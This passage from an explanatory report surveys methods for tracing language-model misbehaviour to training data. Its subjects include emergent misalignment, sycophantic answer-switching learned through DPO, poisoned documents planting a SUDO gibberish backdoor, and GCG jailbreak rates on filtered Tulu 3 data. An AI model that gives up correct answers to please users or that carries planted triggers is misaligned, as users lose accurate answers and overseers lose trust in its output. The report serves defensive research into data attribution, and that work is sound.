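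The team trained nine open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on these texts and then asked them the questions. Each attribution method ranked the documents by how well they seemed to support the model's answer. The table shows how often the original article or a valid rewording of it was in the top ten.

| Form of the question | Best text-similarity method | Activations with text similarity | Trained ranker |
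|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play scenario | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

The activation method averages a model's activations over a document, then estimates whether pushing the model's activations in that direction would make the observed answer more likely. When this score was combined with text similarity, most of the benefit came from text similarity, except on questions with replaced words, where the activations added about 7.5 percentage points.

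The trained ranker did better partly because its training included decoys as examples of wrong sources. It also needed responses whose true source the team already knew, which the engineers investigating the chatbot would not have.

These scores do not measure causation. A method succeeds if a true source is anywhere in the top ten, even if a decoy ranks first. The models' training text also appears to have included the decoys. If a model repeated a changed fact from a decoy, the decoy would be the real origin of the answer, but the benchmark would count only the original article and its rewordings as correct. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused a response.

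### Web pages that match but do not teach

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The risky financial advice in Rosser and Lee's experiment had this effect. Researchers first saw it in models that advocated enslaving humans after being fine-tuned on insecure code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the web text behind this behaviour. They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or computer security. The models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions between 17% and 35% of the time. The search for related text had five steps:

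1. Use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many *features*, to find recognisable patterns such as sarcasm.
2. Find features that are more active after fine-tuning on harmful advice than after fine-tuning on good advice in the same field.
3. Add each promising feature to the activations of a well-behaved model and see whether it starts to misbehave.
4. Rank one million web documents by how strongly they activate the features that caused misbehaviour.
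5. Fine-tune models on the highest-ranked documents.

Step 3 showed that some features affect behaviour. The strongest one, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on requests for a chatbot to become "evil" or uncensored. Adding it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Reducing it in the model fine-tuned on medical advice lowered the rate from 35% to 5.4%. However, only a fifth of the features the team tried caused misalignment, and those that had changed most during fine-tuning were no more likely to cause it.

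The highest-ranked documents included stories about villains, accounts of coercive relationships and sarcastic opinion pieces. To use them for fine-tuning, the team had a language model write a matching question for each document and remove leftovers such as navigation links. The team also had a language model write new questions and answers based on the documents. For comparison, they repeated both experiments with random web documents. The table shows results for 1,000 training examples at the same learning rate.

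| Training examples | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned / incoherent | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned / incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked web text | 2.29% / 73.33% | 4.58% / 32.08% |
| Random web text | 3.75% / 66.25% | 1.67% / 37.08% |
| New answers based on highest-ranked text | 6.25% / 16.25% | 10.42% / 9.58% |
| New answers based on random text | 3.75% / 9.17% | 3.96% / 8.75% |

Training on the web text mostly made the models incoherent, whether the documents ranked highly or not. The team also fine-tuned a model on the top 1,000 documents for each feature it had used to find them, one feature at a time, and 21 of the 23 features became more active. Documents can therefore move a model's activations in the expected direction without causing the behaviour.

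The new answers taught more misalignment when they were based on highly ranked documents than on random ones, so the ranking had found relevant subject matter. But the ranking could not show whether a document would teach the behaviour in its existing form. Vetter and colleagues don't know whether the question-and-answer format or the language model's phrasing made the difference. They also used a single random seed, and only one of the four comparisons between ranked and random material was statistically significant on its own.

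The experiment does not establish whether such web pages created these features during pretraining. The four models' pretraining data is not public, so the team searched a similar public collection. Also, fine-tuning a finished model on documents cannot show what the model would have been like if it had never read them. Testing that would have required pretraining models with and without the documents, which the team could not afford.

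### The removal test and its control

In a *removal test*, the developer retrains the model without a suspected slice and checks whether the behaviour disappears. This needs a control, in which the developer retrains the model without a different slice of the same size. The effect of the suspected slice is then

effect = b(control removed) − b(suspect removed)

where b is the rate of bad behaviour after retraining.

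Suppose a fine-tuned chatbot produces gibberish in 90% of tests with the SUDO string, but in only 10% after the developer retrains it without the 2,000 examples from forum 31. As a control, the developer retrains it without 2,000 random examples instead. If the control's rate is 88%, forum 31's effect is 78 percentage points. If it is 12%, the effect is only 2 points, and most of the fall probably came from training on less data.

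Removing a random slice of the same size shows whether removing any data of that amount would have the same effect. A matched slice, with similar subjects and formats, is a stricter control. If forum 31 is a medical forum, the developer could remove 2,000 examples from other medical sites to see whether the problem is specific to the forum or common to medical text. The OLMo 2 audit reported neither control.

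Results also vary between training runs, because the order of the data and other random choices differ. If the rate of bad behaviour has a standard deviation of s between runs, and the developer does m runs with each slice removed, the standard deviation of the measured effect is

s√(2/m)

If s is 10 percentage points, this is about 14 points for one run of each kind and 8 points for three runs of each. A 15-point effect in a single pair of runs could easily be chance.

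### BehaviorTrace: a removal test in reinforcement learning

Nautiyal reports a removal test with a random control in the paper on BehaviorTrace, a set of open tools for checking attribution methods in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model generates responses, called *rollouts*, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The training records therefore do not exist until the model produces them.

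In the experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, learned to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten ordinary fine-tuning examples first gave the model a weak link between the two. Then, during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". In the main experiments, the bonus was available only during the first 200 steps. The rollouts that earned the bonus are the known cause that an attribution method should find.

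The removal tests come from an earlier version of the experiment, in which rollouts could earn the bonus throughout training. Nautiyal ran them with three random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Removing the boosted rollouts reduced the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points for the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts did not change that share for any seed.

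This is good evidence that the boosted rollouts strengthened the behaviour, but they were not its only cause. With the first seed, about 65% of test prompts still produced "QZXBT" after these rollouts were removed, because the ten fine-tuning examples had already taught the link. The measurements are also coarse: with only 20 test prompts, a fall of 15 points means three prompts.

The earlier runs also lack the checks Nautiyal later added to confirm that each run started afresh and finished. In one later run, these checks showed that training had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt. The same fault could invalidate a removal test, because the resumed model might already have learned from the records the developer meant to remove.

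#### Ranking by gradient size alone

The main experiments tested whether attribution methods could find the boosted rollouts. Three methods compared the gradient of each training step with the gradient for producing "QZXBT". A control ranked the steps by gradient size and used no information about the behaviour. The table shows the share of the selected rollouts that were boosted.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
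|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three targeted methods | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Random | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |

Without the control, 40% would look like strong evidence that the targeted methods had found the cause, since it is more than four times chance. The control did about as well because of how this kind of reinforcement learning works. The model generates four responses to each prompt, and the training method gives each response an *advantage*:

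advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one response in a group of four gets a bonus of 8 and the others get 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 3.5. The boosted response then has an advantage of 1.7 and the others −0.6. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the group does not change the model. The bonus creates differences in reward, so steps with boosted responses tend to have larger gradients.

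The methods therefore found the steps in which the model learned something, but not the rollouts that trained it to produce "QZXBT". Among the early steps that changed the model, every method performed within about three percentage points of chance. They could hardly have done better, because the program stored only one combined gradient for the 16 rollouts in each step.

#### Fluency and unstable results

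Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response, using new responses from a model saved at step 100 because the original text was missing from the training logs. By then, 82% to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual for the model. This made *fluency*, the average log-probability that the model assigns to a response's tokens, a good predictor of whether the response contained "QZXBT". A method could therefore seem to detect the behaviour when it was only detecting fluent responses.

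To measure this, Nautiyal took pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with "QZXBT" and one without, and counted how often each method ranked the one with "QZXBT" higher. Guessing would give 50%. With seed 2, fluency alone scored 72.4%, gradient size 72.1% and the best comparison of gradient directions 66.9%.

The next table shows the scores after a correction for fluency.

| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
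|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6% | 72.6% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 73.7% |

An investigator who ran only seed 0 would conclude that gradient direction was useless, and one who ran only seed 1 would conclude the opposite. With a new set of responses from the same seed 1 model, the score for direction fell from 62.4% to 52.6%, which is not clearly better than guessing. The strength of the behaviour also varied, with "QZXBT" appearing in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

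For all three seeds, however, the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to a target that Nautiyal had computed from places where the model actually used the word. It did not match a target computed with "QZXBT" artificially placed at the start of a reply. Measuring only the part of a response that contains the behaviour may therefore work better than averaging over the whole response, as it did for RepT.

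BehaviorTrace tested gradients, not activations, so its results do not show how well activation fingerprints would work. It is also a small study by one independent researcher, using one 1.5-billion-parameter model and one planted word. A text search for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all of the boosted rollouts. The study's main value is in its controls, which researchers could also apply to activation methods. For example, they could rank the data by activation size alone to test whether comparing activations with the bad behaviour improves the ranking.

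### When several slices are each enough

A removal test can miss a source that supplied poisoned data. Suppose forum 31 and forum 112 each supplied 250 poisoned documents, and 250 are enough to plant the SUDO backdoor. Removing either forum leaves the backdoor in place, as does removing a random slice, so the test gives each forum an effect of zero even though together they supplied all the poison. A result of zero shows that the model could learn the behaviour from the rest of the data, but the removed slice may still be harmful.

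The developer could instead remove all the suspected sources together. If the backdoor disappears, restoring only one source in each run shows which of them can produce it alone. With ten suspected sources, this takes 11 retraining runs, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. Restoring sources one at a time would still miss two sources that supplied 125 poisoned documents each, because neither is enough alone. It would also fail if the developer had left a third poisoned source off the list.

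### Behaviour spread through a whole dataset

Sometimes no small group of records is responsible. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked the models 1,000 factual questions that all of them could answer, then replied with objections such as "Are you sure?". OLMo 3 7B changed its answer 12.5% of the time before direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 31.6% afterwards.

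The DPO data had 260,000 preference pairs. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose between responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations.

These pairs taught the model to give in to the user, even though the team found none that openly rewarded doing so. A search found only 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, and in those the accepted response was simply the better answer. The team also used a language model to check every pair for agreement with the user's views. Agreement appeared in 5.9% of accepted responses and 6.4% of rejected ones, so the data did not reward agreement in general either.

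Blank and colleagues then tried to filter out the cause with the activation method that had worked in the OLMo 2 audit, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce the behaviour. The team also trained models on random samples of the pairs written by the two Qwen models:

| Pairs used for training | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
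| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

A random 75,000 pairs from the Qwen portion produced about as much of the behaviour as the full dataset. Blank and colleagues conclude that a developer could remove over 70% of the data without reducing the behaviour. But the experiment does not show that removing any random 70% would have the same result, because the pairs all came from the Qwen portion.

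A removal test on a small slice of such data would probably show no effect. Removing 10,000 pairs would leave more than enough for the model to learn the behaviour, and the random control would give the same result. Testing every small slice could suggest that the dataset did not cause the behaviour, even though training on it did.

#### Replacing the source

The team did find a cause by looking at which models had written the responses. It kept the prompts from the Qwen portion but had other models answer them, then repeated the training. The table shows four of the model pairs it used.

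| Accepted responses from (own rate) | Rejected responses from (own rate) | Rate in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

These figures are from the paper's appendix, and its main text gives 35% for the first pair. The trained model tended to abandon more correct answers when the model behind the accepted responses did so much more often than the model behind the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues measured this difference as

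ln(accepted model's rate / rejected model's rate)

This is about 3.1 for the first pair in the table and −3.1 for the last. Across the 15 pairs of models they trained with, it explained about three quarters of the variation in the result (R² = 0.76).

Replacing a source, unlike removing it, keeps the number of records and the prompts the same. It can also show that a combination of sources caused the behaviour. The rate rose to 38.1% when training favoured Qwen3-32B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's, but fell to 0.6% when the labels were swapped. When the team used ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted responses alone, the rate was 21.3%.

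A developer would need provenance records that show which model wrote each response in a pair. An over-representation ratio would not help within the Qwen portion, because one model wrote every accepted response, leaving no other source for comparison.

Removing the Qwen portion would not have fully solved the problem, because training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged still raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. Blank and colleagues suggest that larger models tend both to write better responses and to give in more often, so choosing the better response also favours models that give in. They tested only trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and only on factual multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may differ in larger models or in ordinary conversation.

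## What changes with billions of records

The chatbot company trained on ten million documents, which is small by current standards. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 3.2 billion in the training data of OLMo 2 32B. A developer can buy the extra disks and processors needed to investigate at that scale, but a bigger budget doesn't remove two other difficulties. A few hundred poisoned documents are hard to pick out from a billion clean ones, and investigators can't search data or provenance records they don't have.

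### Storage and computing

In many models with about 7 billion parameters, each layer passes on 4,096 activations per token. If a developer keeps one such vector per document, at two bytes per number, a fingerprint takes 8,192 bytes, or about 8 kB. A billion documents then need

1,000,000,000 × 8,192 bytes ≈ 8.2 TB

which fits on a few disks. Keeping 28 layers instead of one would take about 230 TB. Keeping a vector for every token would take about 8,200 TB for one layer, if documents averaged 1,000 tokens.

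Measurements in *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) agree with this estimate. The team used OLMo 3 7B and stored one vector of last-layer activations for each of 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, which took 17 GiB, or about 8 kB per example. They also stored compressed gradients, once with LoGra, a method from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), and once with their own method, LoRIF, which compresses them further. The third column of the table scales the measured storage up in proportion.

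| What the developer stores | 2.2 million examples | A billion examples | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 17 GiB | 8 TB | 7 seconds | 0.14% |
| LoGra gradients | 1,639 GiB | 800 TB | 782 seconds | 0.55% |
| LoRIF gradients, smaller version | 81 GiB | 40 TB | 36 seconds | 0.50% |
| LoRIF gradients, larger version | 647 GiB | 316 TB | 470 seconds | 0.99% |

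The team calculated the *tail-patch score* by training the finished model for one more step on the eight highest-ranked examples and measuring how much more probable the response under investigation became. Activations took the least storage and scored worst. The measure may favour gradient methods, which look for examples that change the weights. But activations also did badly when the team retrained a small model on random halves of its data and compared the results with each method's predictions. Predictions from activations had a correlation of 0.01 with the real results, compared with 0.34 for the best version of LoRIF.

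RepT's near-perfect result on a planted backdoor is evidence to the contrary, though RepT uses a gradient alongside the activations and selects its layer carefully. The 8 TB index is cheap, but a developer can't assume it will find the cause of every kind of behaviour.

#### The price of computing a billion fingerprints

In the OLMo 2 audit, Xiao and Aranguri needed 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, to rank 378,341 preference pairs by their activations. At the same cost per record, a billion would take

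12 × 1,000,000,000 / 378,341 ≈ 32,000 hours

At the paper's price of $2.50 an hour, that comes to about $80,000. Scaled the same way, LESS, the gradient method in the audit, would cost about $850,000, and the language-model judge would cost $1.3 million.

These prices assume a 7-billion-parameter model and records about as long as the audit's pairs. The computation needed grows roughly in proportion to both, so a model ten times larger would raise $80,000 to $800,000, and records twice as long would double that. Computing activations takes only a forward pass, while training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation. Fingerprinting a whole corpus therefore takes about a third of the computation used for one round of training on it. If that training cost $30 million, the fingerprints would cost around $10 million. The developer could save money by running the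 model on only the start of each document.

The developer may also have to rebuild the index for each new version of the model, because Li and colleagues build theirs for one fixed checkpoint. Building it took about 70 hours on one processor for OLMo 3 7B, and up to 200 hours on two for the 3.8 million fine-tuning examples of Apertus 70B. Activation fingerprints might remain usable after a light round of further training. Xiao and Aranguri compared activations on harmful responses before and after preference training and found cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96. They tested only one model and one stage of training, so a developer would have to check old fingerprints before reusing them.

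*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs no index. The method trains one copy of the model to make the observed output more likely and another to make it less likely, then measures how differently the two copies predict each training record. A large difference suggests that the record and the output are connected. But both copies have to process the entire corpus for every output investigated. The OLMo 2 audit also made two passes per pair, so on the same assumptions each investigation of a billion records would cost about $80,000. Berdoz and colleagues tested the method only on small GPT-2-style models, with at most 230 million tokens.

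### SimpleLoRIF and SafeTulu

Gradients need not take ten times as much compute as activations. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute enough to process a full fine-tuning dataset in about an hour. They use their method, SimpleLoRIF, to look for ordinary-looking examples that make a model less safe.

#### How it compresses a gradient

SimpleLoRIF never builds a layer's full table of gradients. It multiplies the layer's input activations, X, and the gradients of its outputs, δY, by fixed random matrices that shrink each to 32 numbers per token. It then combines them:

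M = (δY P₁)ᵀ (X P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the random matrices, and M has 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. The method then finds two lists of 32 numbers, u and v, whose product uvᵀ is as close to M as possible. Only these 64 numbers go into storage. The similarity of two examples is

s = Σ (u · u′)(v · v′)

where the sum runs over the layers. This gives the same answer as rebuilding both tables, multiplying them number by number and adding up. For example, u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) stand for a table with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), while u′ = (1, 1) and v′ = (1, 0) stand for one with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0). Multiplying the tables gives 3 + 6 = 9, and the formula gives 3 × 3 = 9.

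Reddy and colleagues took two shortcuts. They dropped the part of LoRIF that corrects for how gradients change as the weights change, because they only wanted a ranking. They also computed gradients for only the model's last four blocks (groups of layers), so the backward pass could stop early. In a test with mathematics questions, using two blocks was noticeably less accurate than using four, and using six or eight added little accuracy.

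The team processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in 1 hour and 1 minute on eight H100s. At that rate, a billion examples would take about 8,700 H100 hours, or $22,000 at the OLMo 2 audit's price per H100 hour. The run was fast partly because the team computed the gradients with a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. The scores therefore reflect how that model would respond to the data, and a larger model might respond differently.

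#### Connecting insecure code to other harm

The team first tested the method on emergent misalignment. They collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from two models fine-tuned on insecure code, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. The *AUC* is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so guessing gives 0.5.

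| Model computing the gradients | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The Mistral result is good evidence of a connection that no text search would find, since the code and the harmful answers share no subject. The Qwen result is much weaker. Its AUC was already 0.552 before the model had learned to misbehave, and it fell well below chance when the team used Mistral's harmful answers. An investigator with only the Qwen model could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

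#### Filtering Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues next compared every Tulu 3 example with 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, removed the most similar 20%, and called the remainder SafeTulu. They fine-tuned four models on it and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

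| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Language-model judge's 20% removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Scores on tests of general ability stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset. This is stronger evidence than the removal of four generating models in the OLMo 2 audit, because the random control rules out training on less data as the explanation for the fall in the three smaller models. Training on less data may still explain part of the fall in Llama 3.1 8B.

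This filters the data but does not locate a cause in the sense the chatbot engineers need. Twenty percent of Tulu 3 is about 188,000 examples, far too many to read, and the harm did not come from a small group at the top of the list. For Llama 3.2 1B, removing 5% of the data lowered the attack's success rate from 38.0% to 35.0%, and removing 10% lowered it to 33.7%. Removing 40% raised it to 39.0%, so the larger cut must have included data that kept the model safe.

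The sources of the removed examples show the same limitation. The filter removed 7.9% of NuminaMath, a mathematics collection, and 39.4% of WildJailbreak, which gives WildJailbreak an over-representation ratio of about 2. Yet one of the removed WildJailbreak records is a plain refusal of an illegal request, which is unlikely to teach a model to comply. It may have scored highly because the request was about the same subject as the unsafe responses. Nobody had poisoned Tulu 3, and Reddy and colleagues leave using SimpleLoRIF against planted poison to future work.

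### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applies a gradient method, TrackStar, to every passage that an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on. The corpus, C4, has 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and adjusts it so that long or unusual passages do not dominate. The index took up 87 TB.

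The team tried to trace about 5,400 factual statements, such as the city where a company was founded, to training passages. TrackStar ranked a passage that states the fact in its top ten for 51.5% of the statements, compared with 84.5% for BM25, the word-matching method. But training for one more step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than training on BM25's did, with tail-patch scores of 2.11% and 0.83%. The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer.

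An investigator cares about the second kind, but these influential passages can be hard to tell from noise. For the statement that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, TrackStar's top result was a page about a comedy podcast. When the model gave a wrong answer, only 7.1% of the top-ranked passages supported that answer. Many of the others only shared a name with the question.

Success on a small dataset also doesn't reliably predict success on a large one. TRAK, an older gradient method, scored 0.401 at finding the right sentence among about 300, on a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always ranks first. Among 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001. Chang and colleagues attribute most of this drop to details of TRAK that they could correct, and TrackStar scored 0.365 on the larger set. RepT and Poison Forensics have not been tested in a comparable way, so their near-perfect scores on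 thousands of records are weak evidence of how they would perform on billions.

#### Verbatim matches

OLMoTrace, the system that Liu and colleagues built, searches a far larger corpus because it doesn't use the model at all. It relies on an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. It then traces a response as follows:

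1. Find the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, because they are long or contain rare words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents with BM25.

OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to trace a response through 4.6 trillion tokens, on one machine with 40 TB of fast disks and no graphics processors. For most pretraining documents, it also shows the address of the original web page. It is unusual among these systems because it links an output to a named source.

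Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a document and an output does not mean the document caused the output. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that when OLMo 2 32B made moral judgements, 86% of the words that matched training data were in its reasoning and only about 1% were in its decision. The matches could show where the model got its phrases but not why it decided as it did.

Small changes also defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did well on 7-token pieces of code but fell far behind a rival method on pieces longer than 15 tokens. Renaming the variables had broken the code into short matches that many documents share. The chatbot's gibberish would similarly have no long match in any poisoned document, because each one contained different random words.

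| Method | Largest corpus in these tests | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | 3.2 billion documents | Identical wording |
| TrackStar | 365 million passages | Estimated influence on an output |
| LoRIF | 3.8 million examples | Estimated influence on an output |
| Activation search in the LoRIF tests | 2.2 million examples | Similar activations |
| SimpleLoRIF | 939,343 examples | Similar gradients |

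The activation search covered less than a thousandth as many records as OLMoTrace. A developer could combine the two, using text search to find perhaps 10,000 candidates and computing fingerprints only for those. At the OLMo 2 audit's rate, the fingerprints would cost less than a dollar. The combined search would miss any poisoned document that shares no distinctive words with the failure.

Removal tests are the hardest part to scale. Chang and colleagues used the tail-patch score because they considered it infeasible to repeat pretraining without selected passages. But the score cannot show whether the model would have learned the behaviour without those passages.

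### Rare poison and false alarms

Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough in the 250-document study. A detector catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It returns

250 × 0.9 = 225 poisoned documents

1,000,000,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents

About one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most one clean document in 4.4 million. Existing detectors have far higher false-positive rates. GradSentry wrongly flagged an average of 3% of examples in clean datasets, which would mean 30 million false alarms in a billion clean documents.

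The insecure-code test shows that a good AUC helps little with rare records. If the scores of secure and insecure examples follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.865 means that a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of secure examples catches only about 6% of insecure ones. At that rate, it would flag about 16 of the 250 poisoned documents, along with a million clean ones.

Paying for a second check helps a little. A language model could check the million flagged documents for about $1,300, at the price of the judge in the OLMo 2 audit. If it also caught 90% of the poison and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean documents, about 200 poisoned and 1,000 clean documents would remain flagged. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both might wrongly flag a badly scanned page or miss a poisoned document written as ordinary prose.

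#### Narrowing the search

The engineers can do much better by searching fewer documents. The table shows the first detector's results on smaller sets that each contain all 250 poisoned documents.

| Set of documents | Size | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 billion | 225 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |
| One suspected source | 1 million | 225 | 1,000 | 18% |
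| Documents containing the trigger | 10,000 | 225 | 10 | 96% |

Each improvement depends on something the engineers may not know. Searching one source helps only if all the poison came from it, the provenance records are right, and the engineers had some other reason to suspect that source. Searching for the trigger works only if they have identified it and the poisoned documents contain it in a form that a text search can find. Even then, the error rate might be higher than 0.1%, because a harmless page that quotes the trigger resembles poison more than an average page does.

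The number of flags alone can sometimes identify the poisoned source. A clean source with a million documents would have about 1,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 32. A source of that size containing all the poison would have about 1,225, or about seven standard deviations more. The engineers could therefore notice the source even though most of its flags were wrong. In a source with 100 million documents, the same 225 extra flags would go unnoticed because the standard deviation is about 316. They would also go unnoticed if the attacker had spread the poison across many sources.

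Even in the clear case, the suspicious source has only about 1.2 times as many flags as expected, and a difference in subject matter or format could easily produce that. Collecting more documents makes chance differences between sources proportionally smaller but leaves these real differences unchanged. With enough data, almost every source will differ from the average by more than chance would explain, whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

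### Who has the data

An outside auditor usually can't run these searches at all. How far an auditor can get depends on what the developer hands over:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Access to the finished chatbot | Look for bad behaviour |
| The model's weights | Compute activations for texts that the auditor supplies |
| The weights and the training data | Search for records that match the behaviour |
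| Provenance records as well | Count the matches by source |
| Training code, intermediate checkpoints and enough computing | Run removal tests |

Few developers provide everything on this list. Xiao and Aranguri wrote in 2026 that OLMo was the only recent, competitive family of open models released with its post-training data and intermediate checkpoints. They say their method can't be checked on other families until other developers do the same. Apertus is at least a partial exception, since Li and colleagues could use its public fine-tuning data and finished model, though they lacked the resources to retrain it.

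The evidence for tracing therefore comes mostly from a few open models. Many widely used models have never had an outside audit of this kind, though their developers may be able to run one privately. Liu and colleagues say OLMoTrace would work for any language model whose provider has the full training data. They also acknowledge tracing can expose copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material in that data, which gives a company reasons to keep such a tool private.

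Sharing the results of a search is easier than sharing the ability to run one. Reddy and colleagues published SafeTulu with an online tool for choosing how much to filter and from which subsets. Researchers whose datasets share sources with Tulu 3 can use the results without computing any gradients. A company with private data could run an index on its own machines and let auditors submit a failure and see the closest records with their sources. The auditors would still have to trust that the company had indexed everything it trained on.
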